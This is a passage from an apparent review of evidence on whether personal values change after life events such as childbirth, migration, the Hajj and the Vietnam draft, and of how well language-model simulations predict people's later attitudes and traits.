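Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies averaging 5,289 participants each. They measured change with Hedges' g, the difference between average scores before and after an event, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. Across all events and values, g was 0.33, a small effect. Heterogeneity was 97.7%, meaning nearly all the variation between results reflected differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Pop and David consider this too high for a single overall effect to mean much, so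 they report results separately for Schwartz's four groups of values.

| Value group | Passage of time | Education | Emigration | Economic events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.37 | 0.31 | Not reported | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Conservation | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Openness to change | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

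Time alone had a larger effect than the event in eight of the eleven comparisons. Pop and David acknowledge that time could explain part of the effect of long processes such as education and emigration. The comparison would be fairer if the table gave change per year, because a study of ageing may span a much longer period than a study of migrants. Either way, these figures don't show that emigrating changes values more than staying at home does.

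All the effects in the table are positive, which is suspicious because openness to change and conservation are opposites. All four value groups cannot rise at once if the scores are centred. Uncentred ratings could all rise if people simply gave higher numbers the second time, but that would reveal little about their priorities. More likely, the analysis recorded the size of each change and dropped its sign. Pop and David write that they hypothesized an effect but not its direction, although they sometimes call the results "increases".

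The financial crisis study by Sortheix and colleagues can help check whether the meta-analysis's figure of +0.23 for openness to change after economic events is a real rise. The study is almost certainly one of the two samples behind that figure, because it is in the meta-analysis's reference list and its 54,931 participants exactly match the largest sample there. Sortheix and colleagues found that all three openness values fell, so for +0.23 to be a real rise, the other sample would have to show an increase large enough to outweigh those falls. The two papers may have calculated the effects differently, since Pop and David worked from average scores and Sortheix and colleagues adjusted for other factors. That might change the size of the effect, but it is less likely to turn three falls into a rise.

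The education results raise the same doubt. The table lists both self-transcendence and self-enhancement at about +0.3, but in Bardi and colleagues' studies of school students and of university students over a year, benevolence fell and power rose.

Ignoring the direction of change also makes effects look larger. Suppose 36 people, the size of the smallest sample in the meta-analysis, answer before and after an event that changes nothing, and their two sets of answers correlate at 0.6. Their average score would still shift by chance, and the average size of that shift, ignoring direction, would be about 0.12 standard deviations. The table's figures for time are also hard to reconcile with the Dutch panel. At the rate universalism rose in that panel, self-transcendence would take about 18 years to change by 0.37.

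The largest effect in the meta-analysis is that of war and terrorism on conservation values, with a g of 0.94 from three samples. The row has 5.847 as both the standard error and Z, the effect divided by its standard error. It must be Z, because the variance in the same row is 0.026, which gives a standard error of 0.16, and 0.936 divided by 0.16 is about 5.8. The misprint doesn't change the result, but Pop and David treat 5.847 as the real standard error and attribute it to small samples and mixed age groups.

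The meta-analysis doesn't establish the direction of the war result, but that direction is probably right, because other studies support a move towards conservation under threat. The meta-analysis's other figures are best read as rough estimates of how much values changed, not in which direction, and they are probably too high. For example, a simulator could match the table by predicting that emigration raises both conservation and openness to change by 0.2, but that prediction would contradict Schwartz's theory.

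### What the panels leave out

Pop and David looked for studies of value change after the birth of a child, but none of their four tables has a row for it. The tables leave out results that were not significant or came from a single study, so the missing row doesn't show that parenthood has no effect. Still, the meta-analysis offers no benchmark for the event that philosophers discuss most. Education is the best-covered event, with nine to eleven samples per value group. Emigration has three or four per group, and war has three for conservation and none for the other groups.

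Most follow-ups are also short. Bardi and colleagues' studies lasted between three months and two years, with two waves each. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes may have been temporary, as the rise in security values after September 2001 was. On such data, a simulator that predicted a brief change could score as well as one that predicted a lasting change.

The hardest gap to fill is evidence about individuals. The event studies mostly report averages, which obscure most of the change in individual people's values. A simulator that predicted the average shift for every mother would match the published finding, but the woman of 30 would learn nothing about herself from it that she couldn't learn from the paper's abstract.

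Panel studies offer a few clues about who changes. In the British data on work and care, new parents with progressive views before the birth became more traditional, while those with conservative views did not change significantly. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the average, which could account for some of the movement among progressive parents. People whose answers fit Schwartz's circle poorly at the start also tend to change more later. Careless answering could also produce this pattern, because people who answer carelessly will fit the circle badly and give different answers the next time.

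## Separating the effect of an experience from selection and changed use of the scale

A panel might show that mothers care more about security than they did before the birth without showing that the child caused the change. A simulator is supposed to predict what any given woman would value if she had a child, but a panel records values after a birth only for women who had one. Most of them chose to, and they may have differed from other women from the start. The birth may also change how a mother reads the questionnaire, so her answers could change even if her values don't.

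### Mothers who wanted a child

Suppose that mothers score higher on security than childless women of the same age. The gap is the sum of two quantities:

gap = effect of the child on the mothers + gap that would exist if nobody had had a child

The second quantity is selection. Panel researchers can reduce it by subtracting the gap between the two groups at the first wave, but this works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the experience. A woman who has just married and bought a flat may be growing more cautious whether or not she has a baby.

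Even a perfect correction gives only the effect of having a child on women who had one, which may be of little use to our woman of 30 if she doesn't want children. Women who want children have often prepared for them, with a willing partner, a flexible job and friends who are parents. A woman without any of these might change more, less or in the opposite direction.

The difference would barely change the result of an ordinary test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the mothers in a panel wanted a child and their security scores rose by 0.2, while the other 5% did not want one and their scores rose by 0.6. A simulator that predicts a rise of 0.2 for everybody is wrong by 0.4 for each mother who did not want a child. That adds 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.008, to its mean squared error. In the constructed example earlier, a simple regression had an error of 0.326, so the mistake would increase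 the error by about 2%.

The remedy is to ask women at the first wave whether they want a child and to score the reluctant ones separately. On these figures, a panel of 400 mothers would include about 20 reluctant women, too few for a firm result. Women who conceive despite using contraception are another possible source, but many of them could have ended the pregnancy and chose not to, so they are not a random sample of reluctant women either.

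### Values that people bring with them

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) shows how much of a role's apparent effect can come from selection. Its three studies followed people entering the police, a university course and a new country. Each tested whether newcomers already held the values that suited the new life, and whether their values then moved further in that direction.

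The police study compared trainees in an English force, in the second week of their course, with 912 Britons of similar age from the European Social Survey. The trainees already valued conformity and power more than the general population, and self-direction less. By then they had been sworn in and fitted for uniforms, but had not yet worked alongside serving officers. Nine months later they had made arrests and spent time in places such as prisons, and none of their values had changed significantly on average.

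Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized change but not a small one. Still, the result points to a risk for simulators that learn from descriptions of people in a role. A simulator that has learned that police officers value conformity might predict that joining the police makes a person more conformist, when these trainees already valued conformity on arrival.

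Bardi and colleagues surveyed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of each of their three years at university. From the first month, the psychology students put more weight on benevolence and universalism and less on power than the business students did. Neither group moved further in that direction. Because a month at university might already have shaped the students' values, the researchers also surveyed people who were due to start 8 to 11 months later and were fairly sure which subject they would study. The same differences appeared, including a 1.29-point gap in power on a nine-point scale.

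Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year valued power more than they had in their first. But the data cannot show whether considering management led them to value power more, or the reverse.

The study of Polish migrants to Britain found the clearest change. Migrants were surveyed within three months of arrival and twice more at nine-month intervals. The analysis covers the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered all three surveys. The European Social Survey provided comparison samples of young adults in Poland and Britain. The scores are centred, so a negative score means that people rate the value below their own average.

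| Value | People in Poland | Migrants soon after arrival | The same migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

The migrants started out rating the importance of power 0.72 lower than people in Poland did, and their rating rose by 0.31 after they arrived. Because of this initial difference, a researcher who had only the later survey would wrongly conclude that emigrating lowers the importance of power by 0.41. For self-direction, the same comparison would get the direction of the effect right but exaggerate its size, since 0.17 of the final gap of 0.42 was there from the start.

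The migrants' later changes may not be due to migration either, because nobody surveyed a matching group in Poland over the same 18 months. The study ran from 2007 to 2009, a period that included the financial crisis. The crisis probably did not cause the rise in self-direction, though, because young Europeans in the crisis study described earlier came to value self-direction less.

Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change only when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who values independence can pursue it at weekends, while a migrant has a new job, language, home and circle of friends. Three studies with different samples and time spans can do little more than suggest this. Bardi and colleagues add that people who choose a transition have less need to change because their values already fit it, and they call for research on transitions people did not choose.

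### A pilgrimage by lottery

Saudi Arabia limits how many pilgrims each large Muslim country may send on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, and Pakistan gives out most of its government places by lottery. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) uses the draw for the pilgrimage of January 2006, in which 59% of the 134,948 applicants won. Every applicant wanted to go, and a computer drew the winners. Age, sex, education and other recorded details did not predict who won.

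Five to eight months after the Hajj, interviewers surveyed 1,605 Sunni applicants in nine districts. Nobody had surveyed them beforehand, because the lottery took place less than a month after the application data became available. As in the dormitory study, the lottery made winners and losers similar on average at the start, so the losers show what the winners would have been like on average if they had stayed home.

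Some people did not do what the lottery decided. Among the losers, 11% went anyway, mostly through private operators, and 1% of winners stayed at home. A plain comparison of the two groups therefore understates the effect, and the researchers in essence rescaled it:

effect of going = (winners' average − losers' average) / (0.99 − 0.11)

The calculation assumes that the draw changes people only by sending them to Mecca. Disappointment at losing could break that assumption, but it should have made the losers more distressed than the winners, and the winners were more distressed. A harder problem is that interviewers reached 66.5% of the winners they tried and 60.0% of the losers. Clingingsmith and colleagues repeated the analysis without the nine sub-districts where the imbalance was worst, and the main results held.

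| Answer | Without the Hajj | With the Hajj |
|---|---|---|
| Girls should attend school | 93% | 96% |
| Wants daughters or granddaughters to work | 54% | 60% |
| Peace with India is important | 91% | 96% |
| Osama bin Laden's goals are incorrect | 6.8% | 13.1% |

Pilgrims also fasted and prayed more, relied less on local customs such as amulets, and were 22% more likely to declare that people of different religions are equal. On combined scales of tolerance, most effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. Female pilgrims reported more distress than women who had stayed at home, but no lower satisfaction with life. Feelings and attitudes may also change separately after a birth.

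These answers are a good test of a simulator because informed people disagreed in advance about the result. British intelligence officers had begun to monitor pilgrims after learning that some of the London bombers of 2005 had been on the Hajj. A simulator that reflected this worry would wrongly predict that the Hajj increases hostility to outsiders. The researcher can give the simulator each applicant's age, sex, education and district, have it predict their answers with and without the Hajj, and compare the predicted difference with the real one. Without answers from before the Hajj, however, the test can cover only averages and subgroups.

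The estimate applies to the nearly nine in ten applicants whose going depended on the draw, not to those who would have gone with a private operator if they had lost, or to Pakistanis who never applied. The typical applicant had saved for more than four years, and the trip cost about two and a half times Pakistan's annual income per head. A lottery among such people removes prior differences between those who went and those who stayed, but it doesn't show how the trip would affect someone who had no wish to go. Similarly, a lottery for motherhood among women who want children would not show how motherhood would affect a woman who is reluctant to have them.

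### The draft

The Vietnam draft lottery covered men who had not applied to take part. In 1969 the American government randomly assigned a number to each date of birth, and men with low numbers faced being called up first. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a panel study that had questioned high school seniors in 1965 and again after the lottery. Because the panel combines a random draw with a record of the men's earlier opinions, researchers could use it to test predictions about individuals.

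Of 260 men in the panel, those with low draft numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers. The immediate effects appeared only among college-bound students. Military service did not account for these effects, so the threat of being sent to Vietnam changed these men. This result cannot be used to score a simulator's predictions about the effect of fighting in a war, because that is a different experience.

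Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, tried to isolate the effect of military service using General Social Surveys from 1978 to 2021, in which the survey organisation had matched men's birth dates to the draft results. Among white men born between 1950 and 1952, having a number called raised the chance of serving by 17.1 percentage points. The increase was only 2.4 points among men born between 1944 and 1949, because many had already enlisted or obtained deferments. Men born in 1953 received numbers, but the government called none of them up.

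Among men born from 1950 to 1952, those whose draft numbers were called went on to express less negative attitudes to Black people than those whose numbers were not. The other two groups showed no such difference, which fits the idea that serving alongside Black soldiers changed attitudes and the number alone did not. But the finding is tentative and needs a second test, because Green and Hyman-Metzger tested many outcomes and the results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for this. Their plan, written before the analysis, also did not separate the men born before 1950 from the younger ones.

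The 17.1 points also limit what the study can show about soldiers. If the lottery's whole effect came through service, the effect on a man who served because of the lottery would be nearly six times the difference between called and uncalled men, and the margin of error would grow by the same factor. This estimate would apply only to the roughly one man in six whose service the draw decided, and not to volunteers, who would have served whatever their number.

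Other studies of the draft found less. In a survey of 141 University of Virginia students, listed in a table in Davenport, Green and Hanson's *Appendices* (2018), men with safe numbers were, if anything, more likely to come to favour immediate withdrawal from Vietnam, though the difference was not significant. The main paper, *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018), used surveys conducted between 2014 and 2016 of men who had been eligible for the draft, and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of political attitudes. Erikson and Stoker had still found traces in the 1990s. So a simulator that correctly predicted a man's politics in 1973 might be wrong about him at 65.

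### Other uses of chance

None of these studies used a Schwartz questionnaire. The Hajj and draft surveys measured attitudes, which are probably easier to change than basic values. A lottery that decides who emigrates would be a good setting for measuring basic values. New Zealand has used a ballot to choose among Tongans who apply to settle there, and the economists David McKenzie, John Gibson and Steven Stillman compared winners' incomes with losers'. They found that most of the usual methods for estimating migrants' gains without a ballot overstate them. Giving applicants a values questionnaire before the draw and again some years later, then comparing winners with losers, would show how migration affects the values of people who want to migrate.

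Fertility treatment is the closest thing to a lottery for parenthood. Among women of similar age and health who have a first round of treatment, luck plays a large part in who conceives, and economists have used this to study mothers' earnings. The same approach could be used to study values, but every woman in the sample badly wants a child, and those whose treatment fails are not a neutral comparison group because they have been through a painful experience.

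Even with chance assignment, researchers can score a winner's answers after the Hajj against a prediction for that person, but they can't observe how the same person would have answered after staying at home. The lottery lets them estimate the average effect, and perhaps the effect for men or for literate people, but not the effect on an individual pilgrim.

### The same answer with a new meaning

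Random assignment does not remove response shift. If having a child changes how women use a questionnaire, then women randomly assigned to have a child would also use it differently.

The idea comes from medicine. Seriously ill patients often rate their quality of life about as highly as healthy people do, which is odd if both groups mean the same thing by their answers. In 1999, the psychologists Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz who developed the value circle) proposed that illness can change the meaning of a person's self-rating in three ways.

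| Component | What changes | How it might look in a new mother |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Her standard for the points on the scale | She now compares herself with other mothers, who all seem more careful, and marks herself lower on security although she has grown more careful |
| Reprioritization | How much one thing matters to her relative to others | She would give up a trip abroad for a safer flat |
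| Reconceptualization | What the thing means to her | "Secure surroundings" used to mean a street without burglars and now includes traffic, stairs and the childminder |

All three changes make it harder for a doctor to tell whether a treatment worked. In a test of simulated values, the simulator is meant to predict reprioritization, while the other two are changes in the measuring instrument. Because the mother has recalibrated, a simulator that correctly predicts her new priorities can score lower, and one that imitates how mothers fill in questionnaires can score higher.

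The distinction between the last two is less clear than the table suggests. If a mother discovers a kind of safety she had never thought about, one could call this a new value rather than a new reading of an old question. Paul would probably expect this from a transformative experience. A single score can't distinguish a woman who cares more about the same thing from one who cares as much about something broader, so a careful test would also ask the mothers to explain in their own words what they took the questions to mean.

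### Trying to tell them apart

The oldest method is the then-test. After the experience, the researcher asks people to rate themselves as they are now and then, by the same standards, as they were before. Suppose a woman scored 4.0 on security before giving birth and 4.2 afterward, then rates her earlier self at 3.6. The researcher treats the difference between 4.0 and 3.6 as recalibration and the rise from 3.6 to 4.2 as the true change.

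The then-test works only if she remembers her earlier self correctly. The MIDUS participants recalled a rise in life satisfaction of 0.53 points, but their ratings had risen by 0.07, so a then-test would give a true improvement of 0.53 and a recalibration of 0.46. The results would be the same if their standards had not changed and their memories were wrong, as Ross's theory would predict.

A second method uses only the answers that people gave at each wave, and tests for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions relate to the underlying value in the same way both times. The usual model of a person's answer to question *j* is

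answer = τ + λ × value + error

where τ (the intercept) is the score that someone at the zero point of the value would give, and λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the value. Each question has its own τ and λ. Researchers fit the model to both waves and check in turn whether the same questions still belong together, whether their loadings are equal and whether their intercepts are equal. A change in the loadings suggests that a question has come to mean something else. If mothers answer one security question half a point higher than their other security answers would predict, its intercept has moved, which suggests recalibration on that question.

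If a mother's standards shift so that the τ of every security question rises by λ × *c*, her answers are exactly the same as if the value itself had risen by *c*, so the method counts this recalibration as real change. Centring helps if she marks everything half a point higher after the birth, because her centred scores stay the same. It does not help if her standards shift only for security, which is where a new mother's standards are most likely to shift.

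The problem is worse with short questionnaires. The 21-question portrait version has about two questions per value, so if the two answers drift apart, the data can't show which one changed. The test also describes groups, not individuals. If half the mothers raise their standards and half lower them, the average intercept stays the same and the test detects neither change.

The police trainees' security scores at the two waves correlated at only 0.12, far below what most studies find, and the reason remains unresolved. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less to others, because a police officer protects public order but risks injury. That would be real change in values. The trainees may instead have begun to read the questions differently, some thinking of public order and others of their own safety. The low correlation could also be due to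 chance, since with 39 people a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. The sample was also too small for an invariance test.

Factual questions are less exposed to these problems than ratings of importance. Clingingsmith and colleagues considered whether pilgrims rated their health lower after the Hajj merely because they had begun to compare themselves with healthier foreigners. But reports of serious injury or illness had doubled, which a new standard of comparison would not easily explain. Clingingsmith and colleagues could not rule out that pilgrims gave more tolerant answers because the Hajj had given them the religious standing to voice opinions they already held. Some of the evidence is harder to explain that way. For example, the share who prayed in a mosque of another school of thought nearly doubled from 4.9%. For mothers, this is another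 reason to check ratings against behaviour.

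## How well computer simulations predict later attitudes and traits

No published test appears to have compared a model's prediction of a person's values after an event with the values that person later held. Someone facing such an event therefore can't look up how often language models have been right about people like them. The closest tests, most of them from 2026, each lack part of this comparison. Some simulate life events for invented people. Others predict real people's later answers without accounting for what happened to them in between, or use real people's life histories but score the predictions only for the group as a whole.

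### Invented people, real kinds of event

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, came closest to simulating the effect of an experience. They measured personality instead of values, using the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) and openness to experience. Their benchmark, BFI-ADAPT, works as follows:

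1. A language model receives a description of an invented person, consisting of a gender, a continent and a short character sketch. There are 100 of these personas.
2. The model fills in a 44-item personality questionnaire as that person.
3. The researchers announce one of 11 events, such as a new job, a divorce or the birth of a child, and ask how the person feels about it. The model writes a reflection.
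4. The model fills in the questionnaire again, with the reflection still in view.

The researchers judged the simulations against a 2017 review by the psychologist Jule Specht, which gives the direction people's traits tend to move after each event. Of the 55 combinations of event and trait, 27 have a clear direction. The table covers seven of the events and the 11 models in the main test, and includes only personas whose trait score moved by more than 0.1 on the five-point scale.

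| Event | Direction in human studies | Moves in that direction, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Conscientiousness up, neuroticism down | 49–96% |
| Promotion | Conscientiousness and openness up, neuroticism down | 53–86% |
| Chronic illness | Neuroticism up; extraversion, conscientiousness and openness down | 46–80% |
| Marriage | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness down | 44–74% |
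| Birth of a child | Extraversion and conscientiousness down | 25–63% |
| Unemployment | Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness down | 20–59% |
| Retirement | Conscientiousness down | 0–39% |

The main direction of change among a model's personas matched the human one in 48% to 70% of the 27 combinations. In the human data, the trait falls in 19 of the 27, so a rule that every trait falls after every event would also score 70%. Nobody would choose that rule without seeing the human results, but it shows that a score of 70% is possible without understanding the events.

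The retirement result is the clearest failure. In the typical model, 64% of personas became more conscientious after retiring and only 7% became less so, whereas human studies find a decline in people who have been retired for some time. The set-up may be partly responsible. The announcement places personas on their last day of work and asks what they will do now, and listing plans may well lead them to rate themselves as organised. The childbirth announcement has the same timing problem because it places personas on the day the baby is born. A model could be right about how parents feel that day and still be marked wrong for failing to describe them two years later.

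The personas also changed about as often where human studies give no reason to expect a clear change as where they do. Depending on the model, between 44% and 84% of personas moved in the typical combination with a known direction, and between 42% and 82% moved in the typical combination without one. The models seem to make personas change somewhat in everything after any major event.

Wang and colleagues also report that only 11% to 16% of the shifts were human-sized, meaning 0.035 to 0.14 points in the expected direction. But they applied that range to single personas, although it comes from averages over many people. A persona's trait score is the mean of eight to ten answers, so it moves in steps of 0.1 to 0.125 points. Its shift falls in the range only if its answers change by a net total of exactly one point.

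Real people's changes would seldom fall in this range either. If their trait scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlated at 0.75 between two waves, their changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and only about one person in ten would fall in the range. The low figure is therefore not evidence that the models' shifts are less realistic than people's.

A similar problem affects the finding that the personas' changes were three to four times too uniform. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.19 points in the typical case, and the researchers compare this with a human figure of 0.5 to 0.8. They call it a "within-trait" spread, and it appears to describe how much people differ in their trait scores at one time, not how much they differ in how they change. The personas' own scores before the event had a spread of about 0.7, well inside the human range. With a correlation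 of *s* between waves, the spread of changes among people would be

0.7 × √(2 × (1 − *s*))

which is about 0.5 if *s* is 0.75 and 0.4 if it is 0.85. On these assumptions the personas' changes are too uniform by a factor of two to two and a half, and some of the remaining gap is questionnaire noise, which affects people much more than it affects a model set to give its most likely answer. The uniformity is probably real but smaller than reported.

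Some of the researchers' further checks suggest that the measurements are reliable. Across eight models, the shifts after an event were 1.6 to 9 times as large as those between two questionnaires with no event in between. Rewording the announcement left the direction of the average shift unchanged in 80% to 93% of combinations. These checks show that a model changes its answers consistently, but those changes could still be wrong about people.

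In another check, each model predicted what its persona would do in ten concrete situations, before and after the event. Changes in these choices were almost unrelated to changes in the trait scores, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105. A simulated mother who rates herself as more cautious may therefore keep making the same choices. People's self-ratings may not match their behaviour either, so this result is hard to interpret without the same measurement on people.

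Even a perfect score on BFI-ADAPT would not answer the woman's question, because the benchmark doesn't check predictions against real people's later answers. Its answer key gives only average directions of change from one review. It also measures traits rather than values, and a mother can put security above stimulation for the first time while remaining as anxious and orderly as before.

### Forecasting real people's next answers

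In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict real people's survey answers eight years ahead. They used Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study that questioned the same adults in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. A model receives a respondent's earlier answers to a question, along with some answers to related questions, and predicts the 2019 answer. In one example, the respondent talked on the phone with friends, neighbours or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011.

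The researchers ran this test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters. The best, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the answers correctly.

Whether 65% is good depends on how often people gave the same answer both times. For the person on the phone, the obvious guess for 2019 is once a day. If repeating the 2011 answer is right 60% of the time, the best model does slightly better than that, but if it is right 70% of the time, the model does worse. Ziems and colleagues do not report this no-change baseline, so their result doesn't show that any of the models predicts change.

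Another doubt is that the same example includes the person's 2019 answer to a question about attending religious services, so the model had some information from the year it was supposed to predict. This is legitimate if the aim is to fill gaps in a survey, but the woman of 30 has no answers from her future. The test also doesn't account for what happened to people between waves, such as the death of a spouse, except where the related questions mention it.

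The study is mainly about whether larger models will do better. The researchers first compared 85 small models with the same design and training text but different amounts of computing. More computing steadily lowered the models' loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct answer. They then used the 35 larger models to convert loss into accuracy. By their estimate, raising the best accuracy by five points would take more than a thousand times as much computing, and accuracy would never exceed about 77%.

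That ceiling deserves less weight than the slow rate of progress. It appears to come from extending a straight line to zero loss. On that line, each fall of 0.36 in loss adds five points of accuracy, so the best model, with a loss of 0.9, has about 12 points left to gain. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100% and get them all right, so the line must bend upwards before that point. In practice, chance in people's lives and noise in their answers limit accuracy, and neither can be estimated from a graph of model performance.

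The 35 models are also old or small by current standards. All are base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to be assistants. Ziems and colleagues chose base models because assistant training tends to narrow the range of opinions a model produces. They leave open whether reasoning models or models that can look things up would forecast better.

They also had the same models predict how groups of people in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning explained 60% of the differences in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. This link tended to be stronger for places whose cities appear more often in web text. A more capable model may therefore describe the values of an emigrant's new country more accurately without describing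 those of the old country any better, and it needs both to predict how the emigrant's values change.

### An older record of failed forecasts

Forecasts of individual lives were disappointing before language models. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers hid the actual outcomes until the teams had submitted their predictions.

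The data included thousands of variables for each family, and many teams used advanced machine learning. The best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship and about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four predictors (three facts about the mother and an earlier measure related to the outcome) did only slightly worse. The test was stricter than most recent ones in one respect, because it compared every team's predictions with this simple baseline.

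Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. These interviews led to the distinction between irreducible and learning error described earlier. Some of the error came from things the questions had missed or measured badly, and some came from events that happened after the last data collection.

A simulator of post-experience values has an advantage over the teams because its input specifies the event, so it doesn't have to predict whether the woman will have a child. But it still can't predict the chance events around the birth, which may matter as much as the birth itself.

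### Agents built from interviews

Park and colleagues' interview study produced some of the most accurate simulations of individuals so far. An AI interviewer talked to about 1,000 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. In their 2024 results, the simulated answers matched about 69% of the real ones.

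The participants also answered the same survey again two weeks later, and repeated only about 81% of their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Scores are adjusted for the questionnaire noise described earlier, so an agent with a score of 1 would predict a person's answers as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later.

However, a score of 0.85 is not evidence that the agents can predict change, because the real and simulated answers concern the same moment in the person's life, with no event in between. Copying the participant's answers from the other questionnaire would score exactly 1, because the researchers defined the scale that way. The agents therefore did considerably worse than a baseline that assumes no change. This is no criticism of them, since their purpose was to predict answers nobody had collected.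 Good agreement in the present is still useful, because a simulator that misjudges what the woman of 30 values now is unlikely to predict her later values correctly, except by luck.

### Real life histories, scored by group

In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models the histories of real people from Understanding Society, a British panel survey that interviews members of the same households about once a year. They simulated 100 people, chosen at random from the 14,104 who took part in all 15 waves between 2009 and 2024.

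Their system, LifeMem, stores each person's experiences in two forms. One is a list of plain sentences describing events, along with facts such as whether the person has friends round for a drink or a meal at least once a month. For each question, the system retrieves the five entries that seem most relevant and most recent. The other form is an adapter, a small set of extra model weights that the researchers train separately for each person and update after every wave.

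This is close to the test that the woman needs, since the people, their experiences and their later answers are all real. But the researchers compared the distribution of answers among the 100 simulated people with the distribution among the 100 real ones, and did not report how often each simulated person gave the same answer as their real counterpart. The table shows their main measure, the KL divergence, for three language models. Lower values mean a closer match, and zero means the two distributions are identical.

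| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile from the start of the panel | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 |
| The profile and five events from other people's lives | 5.57 | 4.73 | 3.78 |
| The profile and five relevant events from the person's own life | 5.29 | 4.33 | 3.55 |
| LifeMem | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 |

Five events from strangers' lives produced about 85% of the improvement produced by five events from the person's own life. The strangers' events contain no information about the person, so they can't have helped the model predict that person. They probably improved the results by making the 100 simulated people differ more from one another, since simulated people usually vary less than real people do. A simulated group can therefore become more like a real one without the simulation predicting any individual more accurately.

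When a study's only evidence is a plausible overall pattern, the researchers may also have produced that pattern through their own choices. For example, a simulated town may recover from a disaster at about the same rate as real towns because of how the researchers chose to describe the disaster or the residents.

The person's own history may help, since LifeMem did clearly better than the version with strangers' events. But Wang and colleagues did not train a second set of adapters on strangers' histories, so it is unclear how much of LifeMem's lead comes from having the right person's history and how much from having a richer history of any sort.

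They also compared how often real and simulated people changed their answers between neighbouring waves. The 50 questions they tracked cover matters such as housing, jobs, income and caring for relatives, and are mostly about circumstances, not values. The researchers say that the version given only a starting profile receives the same text every year and always gives its most likely answer, so its answer to a question should never change if the wording stays the same.

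That frozen simulator did almost as well as LifeMem on the measure of change. With Ministral, its distance from the human pattern was 0.361, against 0.340 for LifeMem, and the difference was not statistically significant. LifeMem had a clearer lead with the other two models, at 0.333 against 0.389 and 0.306 against 0.347. Most real people probably gave the same answer from one year to the next, so a simulator that never changes gets most of the pattern right. The evaluation doesn't include the comparison that would be hardest to beat, which is repeating each real person's answer from the year before.

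### The values of groups

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) predicted values directly, but for groups rather than individuals. They sorted World Values Survey respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 Chinese groups and 23 American ones. For each group and question, the correct answer was the one that most members chose. Their models learned from changes between two rounds of the survey, roughly from 2006 to 2012, and predicted the answers in the next round, in 2017 and 2018.

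Pi and colleagues' best models, which were trained and given descriptions of major news events from the intervening years, scored about 82% for China and 80% for the United States on questions that appeared in training. The untrained versions scored 60% and 54%, but they were given only the group's description, while the trained ones were also given its previous answer. The paper doesn't report the score from simply repeating that previous answer. This could plausibly match or exceed 80%, because a majority choice changes only when enough members change their minds.

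The survey also questions different people each time. The "young" group covers ages 18 to 44, so a man who was 42 in the 2011 American round had moved to the next group by 2017, and a boy who was 12 in 2011 had joined the young group. A forecast for the group can therefore be correct because its membership changed, even if no individual did. The survey rounds were also years old when the researchers trained their models, so the training data may have included published results from them.

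One experiment is more informative about how language models handle events. It tested a model's predictions without the special training, giving the model the group's previous answer and varying the news. For the Chinese groups, the model (Qwen3-14B, judging by the matching figures) scored 67% with no news, 72% with three events chosen to fit the value in question, and 50% with three events chosen at random. The American results follow the same pattern, at 58%, 61% and 44%.

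Irrelevant news hurt the predictions far more than relevant news helped them. A person who reads three unrelated headlines doesn't usually revise an opinion about the family, but the model apparently changed its predictions simply because it was given an event. Similarly, the traits of the invented personas in BFI-ADAPT changed after every event. A researcher who tells a simulator that the woman has had a child should therefore also tell it about something trivial, such as a new kitchen, and see whether her predicted values change nearly as much.

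### Personas with the wrong values from the start

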